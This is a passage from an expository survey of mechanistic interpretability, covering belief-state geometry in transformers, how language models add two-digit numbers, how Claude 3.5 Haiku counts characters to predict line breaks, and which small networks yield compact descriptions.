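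| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

The four-state machine is a fair approximation when the symbols are clear, but an untrained network gives almost the same machine, so we can learn little from it about what training produced. When the symbols are unclear, the machine does no better than chance, although the transformers still predicted almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. Their activations presumably vary smoothly, with no four regions that could serve as states.

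### Present or used

A linear readout shows that a network's activations contain a belief, but not that the network uses it. X found that readouts from untrained networks recovered the beliefs about as well as readouts from trained ones. An untrained network's activations still carry information about recent symbols, and the readout can compute the beliefs from that information.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested the Mess3 network from 2024 by changing its final activations to shift the belief by a chosen amount, then comparing the output with the prediction from Bayes' rule. Changes along the directions found by ordinary regression had almost no effect. One direction held 91.5% of the regression's squared weight, yet the activations varied along it by only about a billionth. This variation is on the scale of rounding error, so the failure may be due more to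 the regression than to the network.

Emneby and colleagues then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The new map recovered the beliefs less accurately, with an error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001, and the fractal looked distorted. But changes along the new map's directions altered the output mostly as Bayes' rule predicts, with an error about 100 times smaller than before.

So the network uses something close to the belief, at least at its last step. Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, so their result does not show that the network updates a belief from symbol to symbol. In Mess3, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so it is hard to tell a belief from a prediction at that point. The two can be told apart in the process with 36 beliefs, but they did not test that process.

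The evidence from more realistic text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*) had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, nudged the model's activations. A smaller model trained on this text represented the correct belief about the variable's state moderately well (R² = 0.49). But a control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped between states at random instead of moving around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current state, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the states follow each other.

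In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what hidden states to expect. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test in which a point's position within the shape had to predict the next word better than any single feature did. None of three random control groups passed. Only one of the five qualified for a steering test. It scored 0.42, and the controls scored at most 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

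Even if large models do represent beliefs, they cannot represent them in full, because a complete belief about a realistic board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has (Shai et al., 2024). A model could compress a belief by splitting the world into independent parts, but nobody knows which parts large models use or what they discard.

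## Addition inside language models

Language models learn to add from text that happens to contain sums. To complete "36 + 59 =", a model could follow an algorithm, such as adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It could also recall a memorised answer, or do something in between. A transformer can learn an addition algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one only on arithmetic and fully verified how it adds, including in rare cases. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 examined models trained on general text, and each gives a different account of how they add.

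### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used numbers from 0 to 300, which these models read as single tokens. The answer is also a single token, so the model has to produce all of it at once.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer and averaged over the four arithmetic operations. About 200 neurons in each of these MLP layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, are enough to compute the answer.

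Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 36 + 59, patterns of the kinds they found would include:

- the second number ends in 9
- the sum is between 90 and 100
- the sum is a multiple of 5
- the sum is odd

Some neurons directly raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern. Each of the last three patterns fits many answers, but only 95 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It lies between an algorithm and memorising individual sums, because the model memorises rules that each cover many sums. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

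Removing all the neurons that follow one rule cut accuracy on problems the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut it less on other problems. So the neurons matter most for the problems their rules cover, but the rules describe them only loosely. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed some rule. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but did not replace them with their rules, so nobody knows how many sums the rules alone would get right.

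The account also explains little about the model's errors. In a comparison of 50 problems answered correctly and 50 answered incorrectly, the incorrectly answered problems matched more rules on average, but the rules' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. This suggests when the model might fail, but not which wrong answer it would give, such as 85 or 96.

### Numbers on a helix

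In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that nine quantities capture most of what these models use to represent a number a. One is a itself, and the others are the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

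| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to give it a sum such as 12 + 59 and replace its internal representation of 12 with the helix representation of 36. This raised the logit for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, by 86% as much as inserting the model's own representation of 36 did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

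In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. They could not isolate the addition itself, the step in which the model combines the two helices into one. The fit is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods.

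The helix predicts particular errors. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. Suppose the logit of each answer were an equal sum of four cosines, one for each of the helix's periods. For 36 + 59, the right answer would score 4, while 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because a shift of 10 affects only the longest wave. The answers 94 and 96 would each score 1.12. The answer 195 would tie with 95, so the model would need the helix's linear component to separate them. GPT-J's actual logits are less regular, but they tend to repeat every 10 numbers, with a slight bias towards smaller answers.

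Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's answers that are 10 too small to the conversion of the helix into logits. Failing to carry the 1 would also turn 95 into 85, but they found that sums requiring a carry were not significantly more common among these errors.

### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP layers with a stand-in made of 30 million more interpretable features, and traced which features led to the answer for 36 + 59. The trace contained two parallel paths:

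- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the tens digit comes from the rough estimate, with no separate carrying step.

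When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same kinds of features as before. The model's description is a compact, discrete and correct way to add, but it does not match the computation they traced. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped how it adds.

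The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, which requires adding the last digits 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path, and that the path is more than a memorised answer to one prompt.

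"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not report what share of two-digit sums the two paths explain. Its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. It also takes the attention patterns as given. The account suggests that some wrong answers would be off by 10. For example, if the estimate for 36 + 59 slipped from 92 to 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of the correct 95. GPT-J does make errors of 10, but the prediction is untested in Haiku.

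### One mechanism at three levels

Despite their different names, the three accounts agree that the model works out several partial facts about the sum in parallel, and that the right answer is the one that fits them all. None of the accounts includes a carry that moves from column to column.

A neuron that reads a wave and fires above a threshold can look as if it follows a rule. For example, a wave of period 100 that peaks when the sum is 95 is above 0.95 only for sums from 90 to 100 and from 190 to 198. A neuron with this threshold follows a range rule, except for the second range, which the line could rule out. A neuron that reads a wave of period 5 with a threshold of 0.5 can fire for exactly the multiples of 5. The helix could therefore describe what the neurons read, the heuristics could describe when they fire, and the two paths could describe what groups of them achieve together.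 *Close enough?*, a 2026 study of multiplication errors, summarises 2024 work that supports this view. It describes MLP layers that approximate an answer's size with long waves and attention layers that find remainders with short ones.

But the match is incomplete, because some rules, such as "the two numbers are equal", are not waves in either number or in their sum. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark believe they have found an algorithm. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models, since the neurons reported in Llama3-8B include patterns unlike those in GPT-J. A model could also use both heuristics and an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task, where heuristics describe behaviour better than the alternatives,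 but this does not rule out exact computation.

To settle the question, someone would have to predict each neuron's rule from its fitted waves in the same model and check whether the waves also account for the neurons with no clear rule.

### Newer models and longer sums

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports the wave-like representation. It finds that Llama-3.1-8B uses waves and ordinary base-10 addition even for hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, for example, the model would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to waves of particular periods. Like the journal example, these results suggest that models reuse one addition mechanism in many contexts, though the study covers only one model.

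Many newer models read and write numbers one digit at a time, so when they add 36 and 59, they write the 9 of 95 before the 5 and have to anticipate the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" for each column by adding the totals of the columns to its right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100, and so on. Rounding this down gives the carry. In 36 + 59, the ones column totals 15, so the carry potential at the tens column is 1.5 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

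If the estimate is noisy, errors should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. They did, and a noise level of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. At that level, the model would almost never miss the carry in 36 + 59. In 36 + 53, where the potential is 0.9, it would carry wrongly about 2% of the time, and in 36 + 54, where it is exactly 1, it would miss the carry half the time. (These figures only illustrate the formula, because the noise level comes from much longer sums.)

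Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found similar errors in larger models from 2024 and 2025. They asked for the sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits, with no written working. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and two types of error explained most of the wrong answers:

- **Close carries:** the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.
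- **Misalignment:** the model shifts one number by a few places, as if 36 + 59 were 360 + 59.

Together these explained 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. The close carries are the cases where the carry potential is within 0.1 of 1, so they fit the account of Wen and colleagues well. Errors on close carries also seem to occur independently, so a model that gets each one wrong 1% of the time should get a sum with ten of them right about 90% of the time. Misalignment seems to depend on how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

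GPT-J's most common addition error is an answer that is off by 10. A wrong carry into the tens column would produce this error, but carries did not explain GPT-J's errors. Carries are, however, the main weakness of Qwen3-4B. When Wen and colleagues combined the column sums they read from Qwen3-4B's activations with the true carries, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they combined the true column sums with the model's own carries. Similar errors can therefore come from different mechanisms, and an explanation of models that tokenize 36 as one token may not apply to models that split it into 3 and 6.

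### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out the schoolbook method before answering could use its own text to carry the 1, whereas Haiku's explanation came after its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two, four and six digits. Steps written by the final version, which had been through reinforcement learning, led to more accurate answers even when Dalton gave them to the earlier versions.

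The model's activations also contained the carries, but changing them did not reliably change the answer as the schoolbook method predicts. Dalton swapped activations between pairs of problems with opposite carries, choosing cases where only one digit of the answer should change. A learned swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the final version and 1.6% in the earliest. Swapping activations directly never worked. Wen and colleagues changed digits in Qwen3-4B by moving activations along a carry direction, but they intervened at the last layer, just before the output. Their result shows that the direction affects the choice of digit, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes with a carry. Dalton's swaps might also have failed because they were made in the wrong places.

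Giving a model the rule for addition does not make it follow the rule reliably. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave several models a procedure for adding one column at a time and tested them on numbers of 5 to 35 digits. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. One model got the new carry right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always answered 0.

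### How much shorter than a table

For two-digit sums, the shortest discrete description of the behaviour is "add". This is 98% accurate for Llama3.1-8B, and a list of about 200 exceptions would make it exact. For GPT-J, the list would have 1,950 exceptions. As with modular addition, though, this description is not faithful.

The heuristics are mostly discrete, but they are not very compact. Llama3-8B has 3,200 important neurons for addition, and a working program would also need to specify how strongly each one raises or lowers each answer. The helix is compact but continuous, and it doesn't describe how the model adds two helices. Its detailed version is not compact. It uses 27 numbers for each of the 4,587 fitted neurons, or about 124,000 in total, while a complete table of two-digit sums has 10,000 entries. The fitted waves can also depend on the sum, so the description partly relies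 on the result it is meant to explain.

The two paths come closest to a short program, which would estimate the sum, find its last digit, and choose the number ending in that digit that is closest to the estimate. The program would take only a few lines, but to match the model, its estimate would have to be wrong on the same problems. The evidence comes from tracing individual prompts rather than from testing the whole program against the model.

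The evidence for a compact description is weaker still for three-digit sums. GPT-J seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently, and it got only 23% of sums right when Nikankin and colleagues tested it on numbers up to 300. Llama3-8B got 97% right on the same range, but the rules found in it have the gaps already described. No account is therefore compact, discrete and faithful over all two-digit sums, let alone all three-digit ones. A complete program could be checked against the model on every sum, since there are only 10,000 two-digit sums and a million sums of numbers below 1,000, but no such program exists.

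## Counting characters inside a language model

Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of a fixed maximum width, with a line break wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a language model needs to count the characters since the last break, a number the text does not state. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model from the addition study, keeps this count.

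### Does the next word fit?

One of their passages has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", with the space before it would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, and no break is needed.

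A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only token numbers, and the number for "called" doesn't indicate that the word has six letters. The model has to learn the length of each token during training and add up the lengths on the current line. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Each earlier line gives only a range, because it fit but would not have fit with one more word. Finally, the model has to compare the remaining room with the length of a word it has not yet written.

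Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. In the first three, the curve looks like a helix, much like the one that represents numbers in addition. A linear readout after the second layer recovers the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the averages do not lie along a single direction.

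Two interventions show that the model uses these six dimensions. Setting them to zero at one early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum passage, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

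Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together. A typical head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the break indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this into characters at about four per token, and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of each first-layer head lies along a nearly straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

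### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

The table compares four ways a model could store the counts from 0 to 150 as vectors no longer than 1.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Half a circle | 2 | 0.021 |
| Half a circle and a faster circle | 4 | 0.149 |
| A separate dimension for each count | 151 | 1.414 |

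In the third code, each extra character adds 1.2° to the angle on the slow circle and 12° to the angle on the fast one, which the code goes round five times. Neighbouring counts are 11 times as far apart as on the line, so the code can tolerate about 11 times as much noise. It uses three more dimensions than the line, and the model cannot use these as freely for other features. Making the line 11 times as long would separate neighbours equally well, but layer normalisation would undo much of that by rescaling the vectors.

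The fast circle also has a drawback, which is that it returns to the same point after 30 counts. Counts 15 apart are at a distance of 1.43, but counts 30 apart are at a distance of only 0.44. The slow circle still keeps counts 30 apart about three times as far from each other as neighbouring counts. Haiku's curve shows the same pattern. As two counts move apart, their vectors become less similar, then more similar again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that ringing arises naturally when many points, each meant to resemble only its neighbours, have to share a few dimensions.

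### Turning one curve against another

At each line break, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended along a second curve. An attention head then compares this width with the current count by multiplying their vectors. If both were stored along a straight line, a width of 50 would give the counts 40, 50 and 60 scores of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, so the score would keep rising after the count passed the width. In the four-dimensional code, the scores are 0.24, 1 and 0.24, so the score is highest when the count equals the width.

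The head can detect the end of a line in advance by rotating the count before comparing it. Turning the fast circle by 60° and the slow one by 6° moves every count forward by five characters, so the score peaks when five characters remain, whatever the line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). After one such head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The same comparison in a randomly chosen head from that layer shows almost no structure.

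One head cannot measure the space left on the line. The most closely examined head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve that separates all the distances. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance along this curve, and changing them in the aluminum passage changed the model's line-break prediction.

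Near the end of the network, the room left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above a position without one 91% of the time. Some errors come from words the model predicts wrongly.

### Ten features or one curve

The researchers started with a crosscoder, which found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count increases. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position in the line. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

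The curve gives a shorter description of the computation. If there are about as many width features as count features, describing how one head compares them takes about 100 weights, one for each pair. With the two curves, it takes roughly one number, the head's offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". The list of weights also doesn't show that the same shift works at every width.

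But the curve is harder to find, because someone has to know which quantity to look for. The team's first attempt, without features, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Some features that respond to the same range of counts also respond differently to the line's width, which a curve for the count alone cannot show. A formula made of evenly turning circles does not capture how the ranges widen, and it explains up to 10% less variance than the best-fitting directions. The researchers had no geometric description of how the model chooses the next word, so they relied on features there.

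Neither description is strictly discrete, because the feature strengths are real numbers. If one recorded only which features were on, ten overlapping features could distinguish at most 19 ranges. These would average about eight characters each, which is wider than the five-character difference in length between "tin" and "aluminum".

### Circles of days and months

Researchers had already found curved representations in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It argued that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. But GPT-2 also had the circles and got almost none of the questions right, so finding a circle is not enough to show how a model computes.

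Later work on Llama-3.1-8B supports this caution. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model answers month questions by ordinary addition. It also found the circle where the question names the month, but not at layer 18, where the model does the addition. A circle for the answer appears reliably only from about layer 22.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the seven days in three models and tested whether the points between days are meaningful. In Llama-3.1-8B, their main example, moving around the ring at an early layer had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if the model were switching between seven states.

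The researchers also looked for text whose representation would fall between two days. Adding a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the representation towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift caused by the preceding words.

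Other studies support a continuous reading. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output probabilities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that the output changes smoothly when moving along curves for colour and temperature. Gupta and colleagues reproduced smooth changes for weekdays, but only when they intervened close to the output. Closeness to the output is a convincing explanation for the smooth changes with weekdays, but it may not apply to colours, which do vary continuously.

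Haiku's representation of the character count is closer to a continuum, like colour, than to a set of separate categories, like weekdays. After the second layer, readouts of the count have a typical error of about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap and are unlikely to form 150 separate clusters. Gupta and colleagues did not test a quantity of this kind.

Some representations need more than a curve. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in open models with around 100 billion weights. In most of these models, they recovered the positions of objects on a sphere, with a median error as low as 12° to 21° on objects held out from the fit.

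### The same count in other models

According to T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), most of the open models tested represent the count along a similar curve. Three dimensions capture 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, where they capture 79%. Size does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% right, while the much smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more.

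In the stronger models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters. T-Tech had wrapped all the text at 150 characters, so the period may reflect the range of counts measured rather than a fixed property of the models.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where three attention heads track how close a sentence is to a requested number of words. The same heads track the length of random strings. When a prompt contains two strings of equal length, the model stores that length at each string's closing mark. When the researchers replaced the activations at these marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model usually ended a third string early, near the shorter length. As in Haiku, the curves for position and target length line up where the two are equal. The heads'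 output also signals an approaching end in tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, but the researchers picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the behaviour the curve explains. Llama-3.1-8B's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. They then trained the model to move its internal counts onto a perfect helix, without scoring its output.

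| Version of the model | Average error, in characters | Fit to a perfect helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error, which is good evidence that the helix is relevant. But copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, and ordinary training gave the lowest error while barely changing the helix. Most of the model's errors therefore seem to come from something other than imperfections in the helix, and a description of the helix alone would not predict them.

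### A one-line rule

Even if the code is continuous, a discrete rule might still summarise the behaviour:

*Break the line if the count plus the length of the next word, including its space, exceeds the width.*

This rule is far shorter than any account of the curves, and it gives the right answers for "tin" and "aluminum". There is also some evidence that it describes what happens inside the network. The network represents the count and the remaining room separately, and changing either one changed the model's decision. This evidence is narrow because both interventions used the aluminum passage.

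The rule works less well as a description of what models do. The rule is equally accurate on every line, but Llama-3.1-8B's breaks were off by 32.9 characters on average when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. The rule also takes the width as given, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether Haiku uses the longest earlier line or an average of recent ones. Finally, the rule does not specify what to do when several next words are plausible. An ideal predictor would add up the probabilities of all the words that do not fit, but Haiku does not seem to do this.

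Adding noise to the count would make the rule more realistic, because mistakes would be most common when a word barely fits or barely fails to fit. Carrying errors in long sums follow the same pattern. But the size of the noise is a real number, so the rule would no longer be fully discrete.

Some errors appear systematic. In files that record code changes, the string "@@" can mark where the count should start again. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", which disrupted the prediction of a break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, but a few others, mostly from code, were also disruptive. A discrete rule could list these strings as exceptions, but that would make the rule longer, and the researchers found "@@"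 only by examining what the heads do on other kinds of text.

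## What separates the networks that yield a short description

Size does not determine whether a network yields a short description. Researchers fully understand a network with 10 weights and understand one with 226,000 fairly well, but they do not understand one with 432. The table below includes one new case, from *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024). Solving a 2-SAT problem means deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions like "x or y" and "y or not z". The paper's network takes ten such conditions on five variables and is right 99.76% of the time. It combines the two halves of each condition, then evaluates possible assignments, of which there are only 2⁵ = 32.

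| Task | Weights | Description found | Outcome | How checked | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 | Average weighted towards larger numbers | Compact, continuous | Proof | Copying through too few dimensions |
| Modular addition | 226,000 | Sum of cosines | Compact, continuous | Brute force | Why errors cancel |
| Composing permutations | 46,000 | 25 tests sharing five values | Compact, nearly discrete | Proof, for some networks | 45% of networks |
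| Second-largest of two | 10 | Six wedges of a plane | Compact, continuous | Predicted error rate | Almost nothing |
| Second-largest of ten | 432 | Roles of 5 neurons out of 16 | Neither, so far | Sampling | The other 11 neurons |
| Random MLPs | Hundreds of thousands | Statistics of activity | Neither | Comparison with sampling | What each neuron does |
| Most frequent symbol | Up to about 3 million | Three-line program | Compact, partly discrete | Sampling | Untested inputs |
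| Binary addition, recurrent | Smallest that learned it | Program with two bits of memory | Compact, discrete | Proof for the program only | Drift in the network's states |
| 2-SAT | About 400,000 | Parse, then try assignments | Discrete | Sampling, step by step | Last layer known through fitted decision trees |
| Breakout, written by GPT-6 Astra | 20,486 | Python program | Compact, discrete | 49,189 game states | No mismatch found |
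| Predicting Mess3 | Four small layers | Bayes' rule | Compact, continuous | Readouts and interventions | How layers update the belief |
| Two-digit sums in language models | Billions | Waves or heuristics | Continuous, or discrete but long | Interventions | How the two numbers combine |
| Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Two curves, one rotated | Compact, continuous | Interventions | Choice of the next word |

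Researchers chose most of these tasks because they expected to find a short rule, so the table provides little evidence about how common short descriptions are. It can still provide evidence against an explanation of what separates the cases.

### Symmetry in the task

A task is symmetric if some regular change to the input changes the answer predictably. In modular addition, raising one number by 1 always raises the answer by 1. Such symmetries let one calculation cover many inputs, as in composing permutations. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which has no comparable symmetry, only memorised their examples.

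But finding the second-largest of ten numbers is also highly symmetric. Reordering the numbers reorders the possible answers in the same way, and doubling every number doesn't change the answer. The 432-weight network still has no known short description, perhaps because it reads the numbers one at a time and so treats each position differently. Binary addition and Breakout have fairly little symmetry but yielded short programs. Symmetry also can't explain why 45% of the permutation networks don't match an account that fits the rest, since they all learned the same task.

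### Pressure to generalise

A network that answers unseen inputs correctly must have learned some regularity, since most functions have none. The results from decompiling transformers fit this explanation well, because nearly all the transformers that yielded programs also worked on longer inputs.

The 432-weight network is again a counterexample. Its inputs are real numbers that practically never repeat, so its 95.3% accuracy is on new inputs. At 32 bits each, its weights take about 14,000 bits, far less than any table of its inputs. Generalisation requires only a description shorter than the table, and the weights already provide one, so the network can generalise without having a description shorter than its weights.

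Structure can also appear without generalisation, as in the modular-addition networks trained on partly wrong answers. Pressure to generalise seems to help a network learn a regularity, but not to make that regularity easy to state.

### Spare capacity and leftover noise

Training exerts little pressure to remove noise from weights that barely affect the answer. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, this noise weakened the proofs that took the least compute, but it did not prevent researchers from finding the mechanism. Noise therefore affects whether a description can support a proof more than it affects how short the description is.

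Too little capacity may be an even bigger obstacle to a short description. ARC's handmade solution for finding the second-largest of ten numbers needs more neurons than the trained network has. If the trained network tracks similar quantities, some of its neurons must help compute more than one of them.

### Many functions in the same neurons

A language model uses the same weights for addition, line breaks and everything else it does. It may rely on computation in superposition, which means computing more functions in a layer than the layer has neurons.

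*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a task with a one-line description: for every pair of on/off features, compute whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If only a few features are on at a time, a layer can use far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and fires when at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons that have both features as inputs.

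With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and each neuron reads each feature with 10% probability. Then about 100 neurons read both members of a given pair, and about 10 of these also read any given third feature. If exactly three features are on, the average over the pair's 100 neurons is typically as follows.

| Members of the pair that are on | Right answer | Average reading |
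|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.1 |
| One | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.03 |

A cutoff of 0.5 separates these cases easily, so 10,000 neurons can do the work of 499,500. Each neuron serves about 5,000 pairs.

The readings differ from the right answers because other features interfere. The interference depends on which features share neurons, and chance variation in the reading of 0.2 is typically about 0.04 in either direction. If the subsets are random, no rule predicts this variation. One line describes the task, but predicting the exact readings requires the full list of connections, which takes about 4.7 million bits. A proof that doesn't use this list has to allow for both of the other active features connecting to all 100 neurons, which would give a reading of 2 instead of 0.2.

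Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Shi and colleagues caution that the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, which comes to about 25 billion for a million features. The formula also divides by the square of the allowed error, so an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs of features. The example above needs far fewer because it concerns typical readings, while the theorem covers every permitted input.

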